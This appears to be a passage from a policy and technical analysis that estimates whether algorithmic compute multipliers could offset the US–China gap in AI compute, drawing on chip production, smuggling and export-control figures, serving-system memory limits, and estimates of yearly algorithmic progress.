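So 30x is one commentator's order-of-magnitude estimate, and nobody measured it. A logarithmic scale has no natural step, so the number depends on the sizes Nesov picked. If he had compared systems costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, the same argument would have given 10x. He may also have meant mainly that algorithms wouldn't be enough. In his earlier reply, he expected the training systems of 2028–29 to have 2,500 times the raw compute of GPT-4, and thought it plausible that algorithms would add another 5x to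 10x by then. If all labs together manage 5x to 10x over GPT-4's methods, a single lab is very unlikely to have a 30x advantage over its rivals.

### What the argument assumes

Nesov's ratios compare costs, while the multiplier applies to compute. The two can differ widely over several years because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. He estimated that a system with 100,000 H100s could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 times GPT-4's compute. If the $150 billion system is the one he expected to reach 2,500 times GPT-4's compute, the upper step is about 170x in compute but 30x in cost. Most of the difference comes from his assumption that a data centre's performance per dollar improves about 2.2x every two years.

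Export controls can also make compute more expensive for the lab they restrict. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that Chinese labs could use H200s to match a training system built from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at about 50% extra cost. A lab that can buy only H200s and has a thirtieth of its rival's budget would then have a forty-fifth of the compute. Training for three times as long as its rival would shrink the gap from 45x to 15x for that one model.

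Nesov explicitly assumed equal utilization. The assumption probably doesn't matter much. Published utilization figures for large training runs mostly lie between 30% and 55%. If the compute-poor lab runs its chips at 30% of peak speed and its rival at 40%, a 30x gap becomes 40x.

A harder problem is whether the multiplier stays the same at every scale. For a 30x multiplier to make up for a 30x shortage, the small run by the lab with less compute has to match what the rival's method achieves with 30 times the compute. Tests on small models can't establish that, because the rival's method may become more or less efficient as it scales up. Nesov noted that nobody knew how V3's recipe would perform in a compute-optimal run with much more compute. He also expected gains from better data and post-training to run out, since larger models need more good text than exists. So a lab that gets a real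 multiplier from a carefully chosen dataset could lose part of it when it trains a bigger model.

To keep up with a rival, a lab also needs its multiplier to stay exclusive, and Nesov didn't expect that. He thought US labs would shortly reproduce V3 with their larger training systems, so he considered DeepSeek's advantage already gone. Exclusivity doesn't matter if the lab only wants to match an existing model. For example, a lab limited to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs a 4x multiplier over GPT-4's methods to match the original GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whether or not OpenAI has since adopted the same improvements.

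GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes how both things happen at once. As training becomes more efficient, a small company eventually reaches a dangerous capability that first appeared in a large developer's model. By then the large developer, which has also benefited from the better methods, has reached a more dangerous one. A policymaker who wants to prevent a country from gaining a particular capability should therefore worry about multipliers well below 30x, including ones that everybody has. Shared multipliers matter much less if the goal is only to keep American labs ahead.

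### How the required multiplier changes with the gap

The multiplier needed to match a rival equals the compute gap. If performance grows with the logarithm of compute, the multiplier needed to halve the difference in performance is the square root of that gap.

| Rival's lead in compute | Multiplier to match the rival | Multiplier to halve the performance gap | Share of the gap that 3x closes |
|---|---|---|---|
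| 4x | 4x | 2x | 79% |
| 10x | 10x | 3.2x | 48% |
| 30x | 30x | 5.5x | 32% |
| 100x | 100x | 10x | 24% |
| 1,000x | 1,000x | 32x | 16% |

All of these multipliers are relative to the rival's current methods. But V3's 3x or 4x was relative to American methods from about a year earlier, so DeepSeek's position was worse than the last column suggests.

Nesov's number appears twice in the table, as the multiplier that closes a 30x gap and, approximately, as the multiplier that halves a thousandfold gap. In the second case, the lab is still about 32x behind in effective compute and trails by 30 percentage points instead of 60 on Amodei's scale. That might be good enough for a company that sells cheap access to a decent model, but probably not for a government that wants the best one.

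It isn't always obvious which row applies. The 100,000-H100 systems had about 49 times as many chips as the cluster that trained V3. But Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had only two or three times fewer chips than the major US labs, if it really owned the 50,000 Hopper-generation chips that SemiAnalysis reported. Closing the gap would take a multiplier of nearly 50x by the first comparison and 2x or 3x by the second. The larger ratio reflects how many chips DeepSeek used for one run, while the smaller one is a better guide to what it could have trained with all its chips.

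The column for halving the gap is also less certain than the one for matching the rival, because logarithmic returns are only an approximation. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the remaining avoidable error, following a scaling law of the usual form. A thousandfold increase then cuts that error from 100 to about 51. Getting halfway, to about 76, takes about 18x the compute instead of the 32x implied by logarithmic returns, because the early increases remove more error than the later ones. The multiplier needed to match the rival is still 1,000x.

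### Other uses of the number 30

Nobody else seems to have adopted 30x as the multiplier that would overcome chip restrictions, but similar numbers appear in the same debates and are easy to confuse with it. For example, Nvidia has advertised its Blackwell chips as 30 times better than the H200 at inference (running a finished model), which is a claim about hardware rather than a training method.

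The Institute for Progress also considers the 30x figure a best case. Nvidia assumed that the Blackwell chips would run a model stored in 4-bit numbers while the H200s ran one in 8-bit numbers, although H200s can also run 4-bit models and get part of the benefit. Nvidia also relied on Blackwell's larger and faster networks, which most workloads don't need, and compared single chips without allowing for the H200's lower price. After correcting for these choices, the think tank found the two chips about equally cost-effective for many kinds of inference, with Blackwell up to 5x better at the work that suits it best. For training, Blackwell's advantage was about 1.5x.

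Another 30x comes from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which discusses how much AI systems could speed up AI research with a fixed supply of compute. In one economic model it examines, even an unlimited number of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster than today, because they would still need compute for experiments. This 30x is a rate of progress. A lab working at that pace might quickly find a 30x compute multiplier, but the two figures are otherwise unrelated.

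*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimates that American companies would acquire 31 times as much new AI compute as Chinese companies in 2026 if the United States banned all chip exports to China and stopped all smuggling. This is the figure most likely to be confused with Nesov's, because both are ratios of compute, but they match by coincidence and 31x is not independent support for his number. It covers every company in each country and only the chips added in one year, while Nesov compared individual training systems. The gap between one Chinese lab and its American rivals could be much smaller or larger than 31x, depending on the lab's share of China's chips.

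## How large is the compute gap today?

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and its companies are probably adding more than ten times as much as Chinese companies in 2026. The gap between individual labs can be even wider. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two well-known Chinese labs combined. China does better in one respect, the size of its linked systems (groups of chips with connections fast enough to run one large model). Huawei has built one larger than Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

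Most estimates use H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak processing power. This measure ignores memory, connections between chips, and software. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so the Chinese figures below probably overstate what the chips can do in practice.

### The largest training runs

The gap in training compute between leading American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The gap was about tenfold for the first reasoning models, with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's R1 and a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. The gap between the largest runs can also differ from the gap between the best models, because the largest runs don't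 always produce the best models. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and perhaps ByteDance's Doubao Pro, were inefficient for their size.

Data centres give a more current comparison. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia had 19,000 H100e in June 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026. It should reach 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the campus at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. That implies about 1.2 million H100e for Colossus 2 and a gap of 14x. If each site trained one model for 100 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the totals would be:

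- Horinger: 81,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 40% × 8.6 million seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- Colossus 2: 1.2 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 40% × 8.6 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Horinger's total is about 85 times the compute of the V3 run, so in principle China has enough chips in one place to train a far larger model than V3. But Huawei would have to give the whole campus to one customer, and 40% is optimistic for its Ascend chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that each training run Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand chips.

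Chinese companies have since claimed much larger runs on Chinese hardware. Zhipu, a Beijing lab also known as Z.ai, trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on Ascends, according to Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2*. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question. If the accelerators were Huawei's 910C, they would equal about 38,000 H100s. Running them for three months at 30% of peak speed would provide roughly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. There is no evidence so far that Meituan's training run used that much compute.

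### What individual labs have

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, or more than 20 times their average. This spending includes experiments and serving users as well as final training runs. OpenAI's lead was larger. The comparison describes China's independent labs better than its best-supplied ones, because MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups. Alibaba and China Telecom build far more of China's computing infrastructure, and a lab inside a company like Alibaba can use more of it than a start-up can afford.

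Money is part of the reason for the compute gap. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Even without export controls, those firms couldn't buy as many chips as their American rivals unless investors or the Chinese government made up the difference.

Chip counts point to a similar gap. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Josh You guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or at most 1.3 million each on average. In August 2026, Zhipu was serving its GLM-5.3-Flash model on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. Zhipu wouldn't name the suppliers. If all the chips were Ascends, 100,000 of them would be equivalent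 to between 38,000 H100e (for the older 910B) and 76,000 (for the 910C), so the three American labs would have on average at most 17 to 35 times as much each. This comparison is very rough, because Zhipu has other clusters and the American figure is eight months older.

A month earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Zhipu had built a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips, which would be enormous for a company of its size. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, links the report to a jump in the company's share price. Zhipu has had little choice of supplier, because the US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025 and it can't legally buy Nvidia chips.

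Zhipu's new data centre is probably far from full. According to The Standard's *Zhipu AI's stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese-chip-powered data center*, it had begun only partial operation in July. The Standard also mentions several other Zhipu clusters with more than 10,000 chips each, while Xataka reports at least 10,000 chips in the new centre. If those were 910Cs, 10,000 of them would equal about 7,600 H100e. Horinger has 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, so a full one-gigawatt site with the same efficiency would hold about 480,000 H100e, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

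Other Chinese sites have the same problem. Envision, a green-technology company, opened a campus in Ulanqab in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts and room for a million chips, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to add a gigawatt in the same city. China has the land and electricity for such projects, but Xataka concludes that it can build data centres faster than it can make chips to fill them. A gigawatt also yields less computation with Chinese chips, since on Blablová and Rahman's figures an Ascend 910C performs about half as many operations per unit of energy as Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

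The shortage can limit a company's ability to serve users before it limits training. Xataka reports that Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, suspended new subscriptions in July 2026, after releasing its Kimi K3 model, to keep enough compute for its existing customers.

### What China can make, buy and smuggle

According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies a similar share for China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's stock. That implies a stock of about 2 million H100e, compared with about 20 million sold worldwide by then. The smuggling estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

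Huawei is China's main producer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia ships 5.9 million chips equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would then provide under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of the estimate. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the rated performance.

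More than a third of Huawei's 2026 compute also depends on foreign parts. Its chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories have only begun to make in quantity, so Huawei stockpiled Korean memory before the December 2024 ban and smuggled in more afterwards. Blablová and Rahman report that TSMC also made over 2 million processors for front companies buying on Huawei's behalf, in breach of the export controls. The Institute for Progress puts the number at 2.9 million, enough for about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its stockpile of processors and memory in 2026.

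The following table adds up China's supply for 2026. Several rows rest on rough assumptions, and the smuggling row is the least certain.

| Source | Computing power in H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips with Chinese memory | about 510,000 | Epoch AI's estimate of the mix of chips |
| Huawei chips with foreign memory | about 370,000 | Same estimate |
| Other Chinese designers | about 440,000 | Assumes half of Huawei's output, the ratio for 2025 |
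| Smuggled American chips | about 1 million | Assumes smugglers take 4% of American production |
| Licensed H200s | about 60,000 in one quarter | $2.4 billion of sales at an assumed $40,000 each |

The total is about 2.4 million H100e. The 4% comes from the Institute for Progress, which estimated the smuggled share for 2024 and assumed it would stay constant as production grew. This implies more smuggled compute in 2026 alone than Epoch AI's median estimate for all years up to 2025 combined, so the 4% may be too high.

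There is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, though. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI reads the difference of roughly $3 billion as a sign of smuggled chips. The newest chips have reached China too. El Financiero's *Nvidia, en ‘aprietos’* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg investigation found one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, a GB300 NVL72, in a Shanghai data centre. The rack weighs more than 1.5 tonnes, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said that such machines were too big to smuggle. Its owner had listed it as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the loan documents contained its serial number.

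### The scenarios for 2026

In October 2025, the Institute for Progress calculated how much new AI compute American companies would acquire in 2026 for each unit that Chinese companies acquired. The US government was then considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, at about half the price, and the think tank argued against the sale.

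Its calculation starts from American production worth 6.89 million B300s and Chinese production worth 167,000. American customers buy 75% of the American chips that don't go to China, and customers in partner countries buy the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the ratio is therefore:

6.89 million × 75% ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

In the other scenarios, the result depends partly on whether chipmakers can expand production. If they can't, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies and other buyers.

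| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage if production can expand | US advantage if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Export ban, no smuggling | 31x | 31x |
| Export ban, smugglers take 4% of American production | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| All US chipmakers sell heavily to China | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

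The 26% is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls, and the 45% assumes that Chinese companies would stockpile. The last row is an extreme case, because Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them.

The US government never approved the B30A and only a small number of H200s reached China, so the second row is closest to what happened. Production in both countries turned out higher than the institute assumed. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is about 40% above the institute's figure for all of China, and its estimate for Nvidia is also about 40% higher than the institute's. If Nvidia accounts for 63% of American chips, as the institute assumed, American companies will acquire about 27 million H100e in 2026. That is 21 times what Chinese companies will acquire if they rely on Chinese chips, and 11 times the 2.4 million H100e in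 the table of Chinese supply. With half as much smuggling, the second ratio would be 14x.

All of these ratios are higher than the sevenfold gap in the existing stock, so that gap is widening. Epoch AI's *AI chips* adds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, so Chinese supply has to grow at that rate just to keep its share. Memory supply will make that difficult. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even with smuggled memory equal to ten times the Chinese supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

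McGuire claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with the newer figures, because a hundred times Huawei's 880,000 H100e is nearly four times what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. McGuire must have started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's production or expected Nvidia to grow extraordinarily fast. The newer figures fit his claim about exports better. He calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and that many H200s are equivalent to more than three times Huawei's output for 2026.

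All of these figures leave out rented compute. Epoch AI counts only smuggled chips that physically entered China, and the Institute for Progress counts only purchases and smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were available for anyone to rent. If Chinese companies had rented a tenth of that, the rented compute would have equaled nearly half of the entire stock in China. The November 2026 US rule on remote access should reduce such renting.

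### Why linked systems matter

A lab can have plenty of chips and still be unable to run a very large model quickly. A model's parameters have to be held in the memory of the chips that run it. If they don't fit on one chip, the developers split the model across several, and the chips exchange intermediate results in every layer for every token. These exchanges are fast inside a linked system, but between ordinary servers they go over a slower network, which leaves the chips idle much of the time.

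The memory for the parameters is simple to calculate. Eight bits make one byte, so a model with a trillion parameters needs:

- 1 trillion × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits
- 1 trillion × ½ byte = 500 gigabytes at 4 bits

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so it can hold this model only at 4 bits. Eight H200s can just hold it at 8 bits. The comparison with larger systems, using the chip specifications in Blablová and Rahman's article and 141 gigabytes for an H200, is:

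| System | Memory | Most parameters at 8 bits | Most parameters at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 0.6 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | 1.1 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 trillion |
| NVL72 rack with 72 B300s | 20,736 GB | 20.7 trillion | 41.5 trillion |
| Huawei CloudMatrix with 384 Ascend 910Cs | 49,152 GB | 49 trillion | 98 trillion |

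A system can't use all its memory for parameters, because it also has to store the keys and values for each user's text. A model with V3's compact format needs about 9 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. Eight H200s with the trillion-parameter model loaded at 8 bits have 128 gigabytes left, enough for 14 such texts. The NVL72 rack has room for almost 2,200. The rack can hold 30 texts per chip, compared with fewer than two in the H200 server, so it is a much cheaper way to serve the same model to many people.

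Nesov thinks this limit matters more than the shortage of chips. In a comment written after the one with the 30x figure, he argued that having enough total FLOP wouldn't help Chinese labs if the chips were in servers too small for the largest models. He expects the current NVL72 racks to run models with 20 to 25 trillion parameters, which is consistent with the table if each parameter takes 4 bits and about half the memory stays free for users' texts. He expects the racks of 2028 to run models with 400 trillion. He noted that Chinese models had stayed at around a trillion parameters, the size that fits in an 8-chip server.

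The same limit affects training. Reasoning models like R1 improve through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many long attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Most of that work is generating text, so a lab that can only run a large model slowly will also train it slowly at this stage. Pre-training is affected less because the chips process many tokens at once and can do other work while data is in transit.

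Memory may not be why Chinese models have stayed small, however. Suppose a lab wants a model with 20 trillion parameters. With the same proportion of active parameters as V3, about 1.1 trillion would be active. At 40 training tokens per active parameter, roughly the ratio Meta considered compute-optimal for Llama, the lab would need:

6 × 1.1 trillion × 44 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Training such a model would occupy all of Horinger for over three months, even at an optimistic speed. So most Chinese labs would have too little total compute to train one, even if Nvidia sold them the racks.

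### Running large models without Nvidia's racks

DeepSeek ran a model across many ordinary servers before Nvidia's racks were common. Its V3 technical report describes a serving unit of 320 chips in 40 servers, in which almost every chip holds a single expert from each layer. With 80 gigabytes per chip, the unit has 25,600 gigabytes of memory, more than a 72-chip rack of B300s. A lab without large linked systems can therefore fit a model of the size Nesov has in mind in memory, so his claim that no number of 8-chip servers could run one is too strong.

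It would run slowly, though, and DeepSeek's engineers calculated how slowly in their later paper on V3's hardware. Each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes ≈ 6 megabytes per layer

At 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of the network between servers, this takes 121 microseconds. Two batches alternate to keep the chips busy, so each layer takes 242 microseconds and all 61 layers take nearly 15 milliseconds. This limits the model to 67 tokens per second for each user. An NVL72 rack moves data at 900 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are theoretical limits that count only communication time, so the real difference would be smaller. At these speeds, a reasoning model that writes 50,000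 tokens before it answers would need over 12 minutes on the slower network and 42 seconds on the faster one.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a more direct substitute. It connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. According to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, 6,912 optical modules link every chip directly to every other. It can spread a model's experts over 320 processors, one expert each, much as DeepSeek did with its 40 servers but over faster connections. On paper, CloudMatrix has about 1.6 times the computing power of an NVL72 rack of B300s and 2.4 times the memory. Epoch AI says linked systems are arguably where Huawei is most competitive with Nvidia.

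Huawei reaches this performance by using more than five times as many chips, which is expensive. The Institute for Progress says CloudMatrix's performance per watt is 2.5 times lower than that of the best Blackwell servers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimates that CloudMatrix is about half as cost-efficient as the systems American companies can buy. Blablová and Rahman write that CloudMatrix's connections have less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

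The larger obstacle is the number of chips. If Huawei put all 430,000 of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026 into CloudMatrix systems, it would have about 1,100 systems. If Nvidia put only half of its 5.9 million chips into 72-chip racks, it would have about 41,000 racks. A thousand CloudMatrix systems would be plenty for a few labs to train and test very large models, but not enough to serve those models to hundreds of millions of people.

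Zhipu already serves a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 100,000 Chinese chips, and claims that its cost per token is comparable to the cost on mainstream Nvidia chips. But the model has only 300 billion parameters and would fit in a single 8-chip server even at 8 bits, so it doesn't test the memory limit.

### Which gaps a multiplier can offset

A compute multiplier most directly affects the gap between single training runs. If the largest American run has 14 times the compute of the largest Chinese one, as the capacities of Colossus 2 and Horinger suggest, a 14x multiplier that only Chinese labs had would cancel the difference. A multiplier of 3x or 4x, like V3's over older American methods, would close 40% to 50% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, as long as American labs did not adopt it.

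A more efficient training method only partly offsets a gap in a lab's total compute. It frees chips for experiments and for users, but each answer still takes as much compute as before unless the method also reduces the compute needed to run the model, as latent attention did for DeepSeek. The national gap is even harder to offset, because it also determines how many labs a country can support and how many people can use their models. A method would have to spread to most Chinese labs to make up for a national shortage, and by then American labs would almost certainly have it too.

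Compute multipliers don't reduce the need for large linked systems, and some increase it. Mixture of experts cut DeepSeek-V3's training compute, but all 671 billion parameters still have to be in memory. At 8 bits each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than a server with eight H100s has. A dense model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would need 37 gigabytes.

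## How fast do better algorithms add up to 30x?

Better methods probably cut the training compute needed for a given result by 3x to 20x a year. At those rates, a combined gain of 30x takes one to three years. The range is wide because the data are poor and the estimates don't all measure the same thing. Some measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Others are closer to frontier progress, the efficiency gains that help the best-resourced lab build a model better than any before it. Catch-up progress seems to be faster.

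### How researchers estimate the gains

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from the extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that more capital and labour can't explain. The remainder includes the effects of better training data as well as better algorithms, along with any error in the compute figures.

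A statistical model can do the subtraction for many AI models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a scaling law with an extra term:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods, which rises over time. When b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by this factor:

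yearly gain = e^(Δb ÷ k)

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the estimated gain from better methods a lot. If extra compute adds little capability (a low k), better methods must account for most of the improvement, so their estimated gain is large.

A more direct method is to pick a benchmark score, list the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, plot their compute against their release dates, and fit a line. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It needs no formula for capability, but each line is based on only a few models, and outsiders often have to guess how much compute a lab used.

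Researchers can also measure a technique's effect by training a model with modern methods, training it again without that technique, and comparing how much compute each version needs to reach the same error. This isolates the effect much better than data on finished models can. But academic groups can only afford to run these experiments on small models, and the sum of the measured gains leaves out every technique that nobody tested.

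### Estimates from 2x to 60x a year

Much of the later work starts from a figure of about 3x a year, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they found that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2–6x a year and cites a 2024 study, presumably this one. The study by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, and its data end before the first reasoning models.

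With updated data, Epoch AI now gives a much wider interval of 1.5x to 64x a year, around the same central estimate. The newsletter's author, who worked on the 2024 study, also accepts the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the study assumes all labs are equally efficient at any given date. Whitfill calculated that without this assumption the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, or substantially faster. The assumption is certainly wrong. A LessWrong commenter points out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same scores on a common-sense test.

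Ho and colleagues used newer data and estimated a gain of about 6x a year. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which a model gets half marks when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, and found enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the yearly gain was e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x.

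The three families contain only 12 models, and the estimates across them run from 1x a year (no progress at all) to 50x. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which implies 4x. Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20x, but the researchers trust that figure less, though they don't know what is wrong with it. Estimating k from all the models instead of the three families gave 2.7x. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the calculation attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20x. Estimates from individual lines on a graph ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of 10x.

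The highest estimate also comes from lines on a graph. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher (2025) combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and drew a line for every fifth point on the index, showing how the compute needed to reach that score fell over time. On the median line, it fell 16x a year. An average weighted toward scores where many models had set records gave 57x, rounded to 60x in the title.

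The median is more believable, because a few odd models can distort the average. The steepest line, which falls 30,000x a year, starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, but methods don't improve tenfold in a week. When a critic objected to the influence of Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, Scher repeated the calculation without them, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x.

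GPT-4 passed 20 points on the index in March 2023, probably the first model to do so. Seven later models reached that level, each with less compute than the one before, the last in July 2025. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell by 8.6x a year, or roughly 150x over the 28 months. At that rate, the first 30x took about 19 months.

A lab short of compute couldn't freely use all of this progress. The compute figures mostly leave out post-training, and newer models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the tests. Reasoning models also save training compute by using more compute for each answer. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's much larger Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it generates so many more tokens per answer that it costs more to run.

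Scher's forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. To make it testable, Scher predicted the smallest amount of compute that would be used to train a model matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by late September 2026. DeepSeek had used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher expected 1.9 × 10²³ to be enough. The critic, who considered the method unreliable, guessed 3 × 10²³, a reduction of almost 13x. The two expected similar reductions on this index despite disagreeing about the evidence, though the critic thought the index would exaggerate the real gain.

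Experiments give a lower figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study that compared Transformers with LSTMs, implies a gain of 2.23x a year for models trained with 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Most of it came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer and from adopting Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, while smaller techniques added little. But the study covers progress only up to 2023 and takes its figure for better data from other research. It also leaves out post-training and Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting a model's parameters that the LessWrong commenter who brought up Gopher considers a 2x gain on its own.

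Researchers who have looked at all this evidence still disagree. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates 10x a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Reasoning training may explain part of the difference from the older 3x, since the newsletter lists an estimate that early reasoning models alone gave a gain of roughly 10x on maths and science tests. For a model of AI-driven research, Tadepalli pools four estimates into 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5x, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. This is the newest figure, but the main estimate behind it measures how quickly the compute needed to run models has fallen, so the figure isn't strictly a multiplier on training compute.

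### Why catching up is faster than leading

A lab that is catching up knows that the result is possible, and often knows roughly how to achieve it. It may also be able to train on the stronger model's outputs. The leading lab has to find out what works, and it will usually accept an inefficient method if that gets it to a new level of capability first.

This inefficiency also inflates the measurements. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. That gap mostly shows that xAI used a lot of compute for the quality it got, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to over 200 million times in a year. Scher's critic therefore suggested separate estimates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because one number describes neither case well.

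Frontier progress is harder to measure because measuring it requires knowing how good a model would be if a lab had scaled up old methods instead of inventing new ones, and labs rarely do that. Scher mentions that better methods could matter more at the frontier than elsewhere, since a leading lab can't get far without them if extra compute adds less and less there.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide evidence on both kinds of progress from one dataset. They collected MMLU-Pro exam scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and used a regression to split the differences in score into the effects of compute, release period, developer and the individual model. Improvements shared by all developers were worth 7.5x from roughly early 2023 to late 2024, or about 3.5x a year.

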